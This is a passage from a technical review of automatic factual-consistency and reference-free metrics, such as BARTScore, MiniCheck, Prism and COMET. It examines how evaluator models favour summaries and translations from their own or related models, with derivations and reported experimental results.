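A checker that treats the whole summary as one claim can also easily miss a single wrong detail. Two commercial decision models caught only 21 and 19 of the 57. GauntletScore, which used both, caught 33, several of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting a summary into sentences is therefore worth trying with any checker. Splitting sentences further into single facts made little difference to GPT-4 in the MiniCheck tests and lowered the Flan-T5 version's average by 1.4 points.

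Neither of these leaderboard comparisons includes BARTScore. SummaC beat it by nine points on *TRUE*, and the 2026 leaders beat SummaC by more than ten points on LLM-AggreFact. The two benchmarks use different measures, but BARTScore would probably be well behind the 2026 leaders.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined what such averages hide. They compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, the RoBERTa and Flan-T5 versions of MiniCheck, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on synthetic data made with Llama-3.1-405B, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The analysis counts RAGTruth's four distinct parts as separate datasets, which brings the total to fourteen.

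GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. But on five of the fourteen datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged as unsupported. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted about 53% and caught about 68%. Researchers studying a system's errors would therefore see quite different errors depending on which checker they used.

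Model-based estimates of a system's error rate were also unreliable. In one system's summaries of interviews, people found 19.2% of sentences unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck flagged 31.4%, although the two models had almost identical balanced accuracy on this dataset. The gap grew when a single unsupported sentence made a whole summary count as inconsistent. People then judged 49.0% of the summaries inconsistent, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4-turbo and 78.8% for MiniCheck.

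Errors like these can change a ranking. The table shows the percentage of CNN/DailyMail summaries that people and four of the checkers judged inconsistent.

| Summariser | People | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | MiniCheck (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 17.9 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| PEGASUS | 9.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| PegasusDynamic | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
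| T5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |

T5 made the fewest errors according to people, but the most according to GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck overestimated T5's error rate by ten points and slightly underestimated BART's, the opposite of what a bias toward related models would produce. The T5 figures appear to be based on about 50 summaries, so a few verdicts account for most of the difference. Still, a checker can misrank a system without being related to any of the systems it ranks, so a surprising rank for BART is not enough to show that BARTScore favours related models.

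On eight datasets with enough systems to compare, Godbole and Jia tested whether each checker found significant differences between the same pairs of systems as people did. GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. In each case, the checker either missed a difference or found one that people's labels didn't confirm. No checker significantly preferred a system that people had found significantly worse.

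GPT-4-turbo also judged some groups of systems more accurately than others. On recent news, it overestimated the lowest error rate among small systems by 7.3 points, but the lowest among GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by only 0.8 points. This could reflect a bias toward its own model family, but the GPT models were also larger and may have written text that was easier to judge.

All five checkers depended heavily on wording shared between the claim and the source. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that occur in the source. The checkers often rejected supported claims that shared few of these sequences, which penalises accurate paraphrase. They also often accepted unsupported claims that shared many, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. Classifiers can therefore still favour systems that copy from the source.

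The other bias is against claims that combine distant parts of a source. Many checkers, including AlignScore, split long documents into chunks and keep the best result. To isolate the effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on long documents both whole and in chunks of 500 tokens. With chunks, it judged claims to be supported about 6% less often. The change was greatest for claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk. On eight of eleven datasets, more than 10% of these claims went from supported to unsupported, while fewer than 5% went the other way. A system that combines facts from across a report could therefore score worse than one that summarises a single passage.

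Human labels can correct some of the error in a checker's estimated error rates. Godbole and Jia used labelled outputs from one system to choose the threshold at which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimated error rate matched the human one, then applied that threshold to five other systems. On the part of RAGTruth based on web search questions, this reduced the average gap between the estimated and human rates from 14.4 to 3.4 points. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead increased the gap to 20.2 points. A single threshold corrects only the error that all the systems share, so if a checker favours one model family, the labelled sample has to include that family and others.

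## Why a likelihood score can favour its own model

BARTScore rates a summary by the probability that BART would have written it, so a system that writes like BART should score well. This link is less direct for classifiers and question-answering metrics. A short derivation makes the link precise and shows what else raises the score.

### The average score of a generator

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a generator writes summary *y* for source *x*, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives the same summary. If the generator samples its summaries from *q*, their average log-probability under the evaluator is

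$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ splits this into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] = -\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y q \log q\Big)}_{H(q)} - \underbrace{\sum_y q \log \frac{q}{p}}_{D(q \,\|\, p)}$$

$H(q)$ is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its summaries are and is zero if it always writes the same one. $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, which is zero if the generator and the evaluator have identical probabilities and positive otherwise. A generator therefore scores well if its output varies little and its probabilities are close to the evaluator's, whether or not its summaries are true.

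Suppose an article has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, and the evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303.

| Generator | Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy | Divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the evaluator | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 | −0.898 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.898 | 0.896 | −1.794 |
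| Always writes A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.511 | −0.511 |

These scores don't depend on which summary is true. If only C is true, the generator that always writes A is always wrong but scores best, while the reversed generator is right 60% of the time and scores worst. If only A is true, the scores put the three generators in the correct order. Rewarding generators for resembling the evaluator does no harm as long as the evaluator usually gives true summaries a higher probability than false ones.

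A likelihood score can favour one of two equally accurate generators. Suppose A and B are both true but worded differently, and C is false. One generator writes A 90% of the time and C the rest, and another writes B 90% of the time and C the rest. Their outputs are also equally varied, but their average scores are −0.690 and −1.314. This gap of 0.624 is a bias because it comes entirely from wording.

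The same split applies at each token, given the tokens before it. Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a single false word, but not of a pattern that runs through the whole summary. The false weekday in the earlier example lowered the score of a 40-token summary by 0.080. A generator whose next-token probabilities diverge from the evaluator's by an average of 0.1 scores 0.1 lower, however long the summary is.

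### Decoding and length

Summarisers like BART and PEGASUS usually use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial summaries at each step and extends them. The output is therefore close to the generator's most probable summary. Decoding this way reduces the entropy of any generator and so usually raises its score. In the example, the score of the evaluator's own model rises from −0.898 to −0.511 if it always outputs A, and an unrelated model decoded this way also scores −0.511 if A is its most probable summary. The score falls when the generator's most probable summary is improbable under the evaluator, as with the reversed generator, which would go from −1.794 to −2.303 if it always output C.

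Comparing BART summaries from beam search with T5 summaries from sampling could therefore produce a score gap that looks like family bias but comes from the decoding method. Sampling from BART could just as easily hide a real bias towards BART.

BARTScore also divides by the number of tokens, which makes the identity approximate. If all the summaries have the same length, the division only rescales both terms, but if their lengths differ, it can change how they rank. For example, if A, B and C have 10, 20 and 50 tokens, their scores per token are −0.051, −0.060 and −0.046, so the least probable summary scores best. The reversed generator then scores slightly higher on average than the evaluator's own model, at −0.051 compared with −0.053. Systems fine-tuned on the same dataset tend to write summaries of similar length, so the approximation is probably good for them.

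### Measuring the closeness of related models

The identity does not depend on model family. BART-large will favour BART-base over T5 only if BART-base's probabilities are closer to its own than T5's are, which has to be measured.

A study by He and colleagues measured something similar with GPT-2. They fine-tuned its small, medium and large versions on Wikipedia text and had each one continue a set of prompts, sampling every token from the 50 most probable. They then scored the continuations with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7B, a larger model from another developer. The table gives the perplexities, which are *e* raised to minus the average log-probability, so a lower figure means the text was more predictable to the scoring model.

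| Text written by | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

Each row contains one generator's text, so the entropy is fixed and differences within the row reflect how far each evaluator diverges from that generator. Larger language models are normally better at predicting text, but GPT-2 small predicted the output of its own fine-tuned version better than all three larger models did. The resemblance remained after fine-tuning, since no evaluator had exactly the same weights as a generator.

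GPT-2 small also ranked its own version's text first, while OPT-2.7B ranked the same text last. He et al. call this a self-evaluation bias because people generally expect larger GPT models to write better. That assumption is reasonable, but they had no human ratings of these texts to confirm it. GPT-2 small also did not favour its whole family equally, since it gave the medium and large versions of GPT-2 almost the same poor score.

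### A reference-free metric is also a generator

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes a broader argument that also covers metrics without token probabilities. A text generator combines a function that scores every possible output for a given input with a search procedure that looks for the highest-scoring output. A reference-free metric is also a function of the input and the output. Adding a search procedure to it makes a generator, and by definition no other system can beat that generator on the metric. This doesn't work with a reference-based metric, because a system has no access to the reference when it writes.

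They tested the argument on three metrics. Prism-src is the closest to BARTScore. It is one version of Prism, which Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, built from a single translation model trained on 39 languages. The model can act as a paraphraser if it "translates" from Czech into Czech, for example. If $H(a \mid b)$ is the average log-probability per token of text *a* given text *b*, the two versions are

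$$\text{Prism-ref} = \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{translation} \mid \text{reference}) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{reference} \mid \text{translation})$$

$$\text{Prism-src} = H(\text{translation} \mid \text{source})$$

Prism-src is the same calculation as BARTScore in the source-to-summary direction, but with a translation model instead of a summariser. The second metric Deutsch and colleagues tested, COMET-QE, was trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality from the source and the translation. They also tested a version of QuestEval, the question-answering metric for summaries, that gives more weight to questions a CNN/DailyMail reference would be likely to answer.

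Each metric needed a different search for high-scoring outputs. For Prism-src, beam search with the metric's own translation model was enough. For COMET-QE, the search used reranking, which takes a list of candidate translations from an existing system and keeps the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, the search built a summary from source sentences, each time adding the sentence that raised the score most.

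These simple searches beat every competing system on the metric in question. The translation systems came from the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and the summarisers from SummEval and REALSumm. On German-to-English translation, the best WMT system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and reranking scored 0.478.

The highest-scoring texts were often poor. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat, and the translation with the best Prism-src score rendered the hangover as "one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6. On reference-based metrics, the optimised outputs were often average or worse, and the QuestEval summaries were among the lowest in REALSumm on ROUGE-2. Deutsch and colleagues relied on those metrics because new human ratings would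 have cost too much.

They did not test BARTScore, but He and colleagues and *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) later tested it directly for self-bias. The argument clearly applies to BARTScore, since beam search with the CNN/DailyMail checkpoint looks for summaries to which the evaluator assigns high probability, though these need not have the highest possible score. In the stress tests by He and colleagues, the source-to-summary version of BARTScore also failed to penalise a plain copy of the source, which is factually consistent but isn't a summary.

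The argument applies less strongly to a classifier. An entailment checker may give thousands of differently worded summaries a score near 1, so a system can get a top score without resembling any particular model. Any metric computed from the source and output can be optimised, but how much it favours similar models depends on how many different texts score near its maximum.

### Human references that score below machine output

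Deutsch and colleagues also scored the human references. In German-to-English translation, Prism-src scored only one system below the human translations, and QuestEval scored nearly all the summarisers in SummEval and REALSumm above the reference summaries. COMET-QE ranked human translations below machine output less often, perhaps because its training data included human ratings of human translations. Prism was trained on ordinary translation data, and QuestEval's question weights were learned from CNN/DailyMail, so both metrics share training material, or at least a type of it, with the systems they score.

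How damaging this is depends on whether the human texts were better. On CNN/DailyMail, SummEval's raters found the human references less factually consistent than BART's summaries, so a consistency metric that scores BART above the references could be right. The assumption that human texts are better has also become weaker for translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The hangover example is better evidence against Prism-src, because anyone who knows German can see which translation is wrong.

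### Similarity to the metric's own best output

In their last test, Deutsch and colleagues used the output optimised for each metric as a pseudo-reference, a machine-written text in place of a human reference. They used an ordinary reference-based metric to measure how similar each system's output was to the pseudo-reference, then correlated that similarity with the system's reference-free score.

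| Reference-free metric | Measure of similarity to its best output | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 |

"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" concludes that scoring a system with a reference-free metric is roughly the same as comparing its summary with the one the metric's own model would write. If so, a system that writes a better summary than that model loses points for the difference.

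The translation figures are fairly robust. For Prism-src with BERTScore, the lowest correlation in any of the 16 language pairs was 0.80. With BLEURT as the similarity measure instead, the average fell to 0.86 and the correlation for French to German was only 0.16. The summarisation result depends more on the choice of measure. QAEval and QuestEval are both based on question answering, so they may agree partly because their methods are similar. With BERTScore, the correlation on SummEval was 0.62, and it fell to 0.19 when the pseudo-references were reranked BART summaries.

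Machine-written references seem to make metrics less accurate. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, replaced human references with machine translations in which annotators had found no errors. The share of system pairs that the reference-based version of Prism ranked in the same order as human judges fell from 77.0% to 64.0%. For a version fine-tuned on human judgments, it fell only from 77.1% to 67.9%. If a reference-free metric in effect compares a text with machine output, it may lose accuracy in a similar way. But 64.0% is still better than guessing, so a machine-written reference carries some information about quality.

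### A translation test that found no bias

In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked how close an evaluator can be to the systems it scores. They trained their own versions of Prism and used them without references to score WMT 2019 systems for 18 language pairs. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, had an average system-level correlation of 0.883 with human judgments, compared with 0.911 for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human reference.

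When scored by BLEU, the evaluator's own translations ranked around the median for most of the language pairs checked. People had found a significant difference between the two systems in 885 pairs, and the evaluator's ranking matched theirs in 778 of them, compared with 768 for BLEU. It also got more pairs significantly wrong, 61 compared with 37 for BLEU. A model can therefore rank systems that translate better than it does, which counts against the claim that a metric's own ability strictly limits how well it can rank others.

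A likelihood metric may be worse at judging systems stronger than its own model. Thompson and Post found that Prism did better with human references than with the source alone in every language pair except German to Czech, the only pair in which Prism's model translated better than the best competing system. They concluded that references help the evaluator judge systems stronger than itself.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested for bias towards similar systems:

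1. They translated the test text with the evaluator.
2. They computed the BLEU score between each system's translation and the evaluator's, as a measure of how close the two were.
3. For each language pair, they picked out the closest and the farthest system.
4. They compared the rank that the evaluator gave these two systems with the rank that people gave them.

If the evaluator favoured models like its own, it should rank the most similar system too high and the least similar too low. It ranked both similar and dissimilar systems too high in some cases and too low in others, so Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence of a strong bias.

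The test had little chance of detecting a moderate bias towards similar models. It kept only two systems per language pair, and an ordinary ranking mistake could easily hide a small bias. Shared wording is also an imperfect measure of how close two models' probabilities are.

More importantly, the systems may all have been too different from the evaluator to reveal a bias towards similar models. Agrawal and colleagues found that, for most language pairs, their evaluator's wording overlapped less with the other systems' wording than those systems' wording overlapped with each other's. They suggest that this was because the evaluator was trained on multilingual data. Even the closest system was therefore not very similar to it. Scoring BART summaries with BART is different because the two models may share pretraining, fine-tuning data or even weights.

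### Inflated scores and ranking errors

Deutsch and colleagues reply that the two studies measured different things. They argue that the high correlation between a system's Prism-src score and its similarity to Prism's output shows that a bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues merely found no evidence that it harmed the rankings.

A score is inflated if it is higher than an equally good text from an unrelated model would get. A ranking error occurs when a metric places a system higher or lower than human judges would. Suppose people rate an unrelated system slightly above BART, and an unbiased metric would score them −1.00 and −1.10 respectively. A bias of 0.05 in BART's favour would raise its score to −1.05 and leave the order correct, but a bias of 0.15 would raise it to −0.95 and put BART first. If the bias raises every system's score equally, perhaps because they all trained on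 CNN/DailyMail, the ranking doesn't change. A metric can therefore inflate scores without making ranking errors in a given group of systems.

But the correlation that Deutsch and colleagues cite doesn't establish that Prism-src inflates the scores of systems similar to Prism either. Prism's translations are reasonably good, so better systems will tend to resemble them more closely, and better systems should also score higher. Resemblance and score would therefore correlate strongly even if Prism-src gave no undeserved bonus. Separating the effect of resemblance from that of quality requires comparing equally good systems that differ in resemblance, or at least controlling for human ratings, and the pseudo-reference test does neither.

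The optimised translations are better evidence. Prism's own output came first on Prism-src in every language pair but was only average on BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings by comparing a translation with a reference. If BLEURT is even roughly right, Prism-src inflated the scores of Prism's output enough to cause a serious ranking error. Agrawal and colleagues would probably not dispute this, because they assume that an evaluator will favour its own output.

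The reply shows that Agrawal and colleagues did not refute a bias, but the evidence for one is much stronger for the evaluator's own output than for output from similar models. Neither study included a model known to be closely related to the evaluator. When BARTScore scores a summariser that uses the same BART checkpoint, the case is like Prism scoring its own output, and a large bonus is likely. A BART model of another size, or a PEGASUS model with the same fine-tuning data, falls somewhere between that case and the dissimilar systems of WMT 2019.

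### When inflation changes a ranking

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies "metric interference" in translation, where a metric influences a system's output and then scores it. This makes the output resemble what the metric rewards, as a shared model family also does, though the two causes are different.

In one experiment, copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, were fine-tuned on 80,000 translation examples. One copy got a random selection, and three others each got the examples that a different metric had scored highest. On English-to-Chinese translation, each of these three metrics gave its best score to the copy trained on the data it had chosen, which made it hard to tell which filter was best. The difference between filtered and random data was large enough that most metrics still scored the filtered data higher.

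Minimum Bayes risk decoding produced larger distortions. This method generates a pool of candidate translations, compares each with the others using a metric, and keeps the one with the best average score. With COMET as the metric, one system's COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while its score on chrF, which compares short character sequences with a reference, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Scores can also rise on other metrics that correlate with the one used for selection. Replacing a BART evaluator with another model trained on the same summaries may therefore not remove all of the bias.

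*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that the translation system Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human judges put it in the top group for only eight. The organisers think the rankings differed because the system had used COMET to select its translations and they had also used COMET in the automatic ranking.

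The pattern appeared again in 2025. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic results might favour systems that use reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Shy-hunyuan-MT led that year's automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems.

However, an inflated metric isn't always worse than the alternatives, because a metric with no known connection to a system can make enough other errors to be no more accurate. Pombal and colleagues compared the Tower system with its 2024 competitors and measured how well each metric agreed with human judges about which was better, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828 despite the interference, and three other neural metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822. Among only the strongest systems,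 COMET fell to 0.678 and the others to 0.648–0.652.

### Using the score as a diagnostic

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics only as diagnostic tools. Researchers can report them to help understand how a system behaves, but shouldn't conclude that one system is better than another because it scores higher. Their example is the perplexity of a summary under a language model, which is useful as a measure of how predictable the text is to that model. It is useless as a target because the most "fluent" summariser would then be the language model itself.

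For translation, Deutsch and colleagues would rather spend money on human references. This advice doesn't apply to factual consistency, where they accept that a reference has no obvious benefit. They don't offer an automatic alternative without the same weakness.

A complete ban on ranking with such metrics seems too strict, because Agrawal and colleagues' evaluator ranked systems unrelated to it well. A ban on ranking with BARTScore makes more sense when the candidates include BART, especially if the leading scores are close. It is safer to use BARTScore diagnostically within a single system, for example to pick out a BART model's least probable summaries for a person to check, because any bonus that all the summaries share does not affect their order. This method can still miss false statements to which BART assigns a high probability, so the person should also check some of the high-scoring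 summaries.

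## The test on BART, T5 and GPT summarisers

Three experiments provide direct evidence on whether BARTScore favours summaries by BART. Yuan and colleagues ran a small check when they introduced the metric in 2021, and He and colleagues compared BART with T5 in 2022. The largest test is in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, which Yiqi Liu, Nafise Moosavi and Chenghua Lin posted in 2023 and published in 2024.

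### The rank check on REALSumm

Yuan and colleagues ranked 24 of the REALSumm systems twice, once by human scores for content coverage and once by BARTScore with the CNN/DailyMail checkpoint. They subtracted each system's BARTScore rank from its human rank. A system that people ranked fifth and BARTScore ranked second gets +3, because BARTScore placed it three places higher than people did.

Ten of the systems were extractive and 14 were abstractive, including BART itself, a second summariser built on BART called SemSim, and three sizes of T5. Yuan and colleagues plot the differences in a bar chart and conclude only that BARTScore was much better at telling good systems from bad ones when they were abstractive than when they were extractive. They expected this weakness to matter less as more summarisers became abstractive. They don't discuss BART's own bar, so their discussion leaves the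 question of self-bias unanswered.

Even a large bar for BART would have shown little about factual consistency. Yuan and colleagues measured content coverage in the recall direction, which scores the reference given the summary. BART therefore assigns no probability to the summary's words, so a summary cannot score higher simply because BART would have worded it the same way. It could still score higher if BART predicts the reference more easily from phrasing like its own, but that effect is probably smaller.

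Yuan and colleagues also suggested that a better BART summariser could serve directly as a more reliable metric. Self-bias should be strongest when such a summariser scores its own summaries, because the same checkpoint is then both generator and evaluator.

### Three metrics with one formula

Liu, Moosavi and Lin tested BARTScore together with T5Score and GPTScore. BARTScore's creators introduced T5Score in 2022 with Yiwei Qin. It uses T5 instead of BART and offers two kinds of training, generative training like BARTScore's and discriminative training, which teaches the model to tell better texts from worse ones. No discriminatively trained checkpoints were public, so the study used only the generative kind. When this version scores a summary against the source, it runs the BARTScore code with a T5 checkpoint.

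GPTScore adds an instruction. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, define it as

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d, a, S), \theta)$$

Here *h* is the summary, *S* is the source or the reference, and *T* is a template that combines *S* with a description of the task, *d*, and a definition of the quality to measure, *a*. For factuality, *a* is the question "Does the generated text preserve the factual statements of the source text?" Without the template, this is the BARTScore formula, and Fu and colleagues also weight every token equally. The evaluator can be a model other than GPT, despite the metric's name. They tried 19 evaluators, from a version of Flan-T5 (T5 trained to follow instructions) with 80 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

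The instruction changes the probabilities, but the score still measures how probable the summary's words are. Liu, Moosavi and Lin used a simpler version for the GPT models, with only "TL;DR:" between the source and the summary. Their experiment is therefore best understood as a test of one scoring method run with many different models.

### Twenty models scoring one another

The published study used the same 20 models as generators and as evaluators:

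| Model | No fine-tuning on either news dataset | Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | Fine-tuned on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | base, large | base, large | base, large |
| T5 | small, base, large | small, base | small, large |
| Flan-T5 | base, XL | – | – |
| GPT-2 | small, medium, large | – | – |
| GPT-3 | Curie | – | – |
| Cohere Command | one version | – | – |

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers drew 500 random documents from CNN/DailyMail and 500 from XSum.
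2. Each of the 20 generators summarised every document.
3. Each of the 20 evaluators scored all the summaries, first given the source and then given the human-written reference.
4. The researchers rescaled each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each generator.

This gives 400 combinations of evaluator and generator for each dataset and mode. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* shows the scores as heatmaps, with darker cells for higher scores. The diagonal cells, where a model scores its own summaries, were darker than most of the others. The effect was strongest when the evaluator and generator shared the same family, size and fine-tuning, which usually means they were the same checkpoint.

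Darker blocks also appeared around the diagonal, where BART evaluators gave high scores to BART generators of other sizes and T5 evaluators did the same for T5 generators. GPT generators got higher rescaled scores from GPT evaluators than from BART or T5 evaluators.

The diagonal was fainter but still visible when the evaluators used references. A likely reason is that the generator writes from the article, while the evaluator computes the probability of the summary given the reference, which the generator never saw. Two copies of one model will give less similar probabilities when their inputs differ. Factual consistency is usually scored against the source, where the bias was stronger.

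The raised diagonal is the least surprising of these results, since beam search is already designed to find summaries with high probability under the checkpoint. The blocks are more informative because their evaluators and generators belong to the same family but have different weights.

### Shared training data

T5 models fine-tuned on XSum were an exception to the pattern of evaluators favouring their own model family. They gave higher scores to summaries from XSum-tuned BART than to summaries from plain T5, so model family was not the only thing that mattered.

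Fine-tuning on XSum teaches a model to write one short sentence in the style of a BBC introduction. Afterwards, a T5 model's probabilities may well be closer to those of a BART model fine-tuned the same way than to those of a T5 model that never learned this style. Deutsch and colleagues similarly note that generators trained on the same data tend to behave alike and make similar mistakes.

If this explanation is right, the usual BARTScore checkpoint may favour every system fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, including those built on T5 or PEGASUS. Checking only for favouritism towards BART would miss this.

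However, length could also explain the XSum result. XSum-tuned generators write short summaries, and the study found that XSum-tuned evaluators score short summaries higher.

### Long summaries and copied ones

Liu, Moosavi and Lin computed the Spearman correlation between each evaluator's scores and the length of the summaries. Most BART and GPT evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries when scoring against the source, except for those fine-tuned on XSum. They found no such pattern when the evaluators scored against references. BART models without summarisation training wrote the longest summaries, followed by BART models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail.

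This helps explain why GPT evaluators also scored BART's summaries highly in the heatmaps. GPT-2 and BART belong to different families, so family bias can't explain those scores, but a preference for long summaries could.

The preference for length also weakens the evidence of family bias in BARTScore. If BART evaluators score long summaries higher and BART generators write long summaries, a dark block will appear for BART even if the evaluators have no preference for BART's wording. The T5 block is harder to explain this way, because the study reports the preference for length mainly for BART and GPT evaluators.

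Copying may explain why the score rises with length even though it is averaged over tokens. Plain BART learned in pretraining to reproduce its input, so when it receives an article with the instruction "Summarize:", it may mostly repeat the article. Repeated text is easy to predict for any model that has the original as input, and a generator that copies freely will also produce long outputs.

He and colleagues measured how much copying can raise a BARTScore. The CNN/DailyMail checkpoint gave human-written reference summaries an average of −1.376 and complete copies of the articles −0.368. When they summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the copies scored much worse (−166.25) than the references (−82.95). Summing would remove the advantage of copying, but it would also reward overly short summaries.

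A correlation with length can't separate these two causes, and the difference matters for factual consistency. A copied passage is nearly always consistent with its source, so a high score for copying may be justified. A long summary in the system's own words is no more likely to be accurate than a short one, and may well contain more errors.

### What rescaling hides

Rescaling the scores made sense because the raw log-probabilities of different evaluators are not comparable. It preserves the order of the systems within each evaluator, but not the original size of the gaps between them.

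Suppose an evaluator gives its own summaries −0.28, those of a related model −0.36 and those of an unrelated model −0.39. Rescaling the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives the three systems 1, 0.27 and 0. If the comparison also includes a fourth system that writes nonsense and scores −3.00, the same three systems get 1, 0.97 and 0.96, although their summaries have not changed. A self-bias can therefore look large or negligible after rescaling, depending on the worst system in the comparison.

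This also makes it risky to compare two evaluators' rescaled scores for one generator. For example, T5 summaries got higher scores from T5 evaluators than from BART evaluators, but this difference could partly reflect how badly each evaluator scored the weakest of the 20 generators.

### A smaller test with raw scores

He and colleagues had already run a similar test on four models and reported the scores without rescaling. They fine-tuned BART-base, BART-large, T5-small and T5-base on CNN/DailyMail with identical settings and had each model write summaries with beam search. They then used all four models to score each summary given its source.

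| Summaries by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Each of the four evaluators gave its own summaries the highest score. Unless some of the systems were exactly equal in quality, at least three evaluators must therefore have ranked the wrong system first. This is evidence of ranking errors that doesn't depend on human ratings.

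The table also makes it possible to separate the effect of sharing a checkpoint from the effect of sharing a family. Each generator gets one score from itself, one from the other model in its family and two from the other family. If one generator is simply better than the rest and every evaluator rewards this equally, the advantage cancels out when the scores are averaged by relationship:

| Relationship between evaluator and generator | Average score |
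|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | −0.250 |
| Same family, different size | −0.353 |
| Different family | −0.372 |

A model's own summaries gained about 0.10 over those of its relative, while the relative's summaries gained only about 0.02 over those of the other family. The first gain would more than offset the 0.08 that the false weekday took off the score of a 40-token summary in the earlier example, but the second would not.

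He and colleagues conclude that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model. This is true on average, but in their table T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly higher (−0.359) than T5-base's (−0.362). The average family effect was 0.02 across only four models, so it may not carry over to other models.

All four models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the 0.02 is the effect of family when that data is equal. This fits the XSum result in the larger study, where shared fine-tuning data seemed to matter more than shared family. Together, the two experiments suggest that BARTScore has a small bias towards the rest of the BART family, and that much of the resemblance between two summarisers comes from the summaries they were trained on.

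The gap between machine-written and human-written summaries was far larger. BART-large had a perplexity of 3.68 on the human references, or an average log-probability of about −1.30. It scored T5's summaries at −0.39, about 0.9 higher. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy, since the references had lower consistency ratings in SummEval. But human summaries will probably come last in a BARTScore comparison even if they are as accurate as the rest.

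### How far the rankings went wrong

He et al. also scored the four systems against the references, using the precision direction and the BART checkpoint with extra paraphrase training. BART-large scored highest at −3.762, followed by T5-base at −3.786, BART-base at −3.790 and T5-small at −3.847. The T5-small evaluator, using only the source, had ranked the systems in the reverse order.

The BART-large evaluator, the closest of the four to ordinary BARTScore, did much better. Its ranking differs only in placing BART-base above T5-base, and the reference-based scores of those two are 0.004 apart. A strong self-bias may therefore distort a ranking only slightly when the evaluator's own model is the best system, though it distorts the ranking more when that model is one of the weakest, as T5-small probably was.

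The reference-based evaluator is also a BART model, so it may also favour BART summarisers. But ranking the models by their perplexity on the human references gives the same order, with BART-large best and T5-small worst. This is only modest support for the ranking, because perplexities from different model families aren't strictly comparable.

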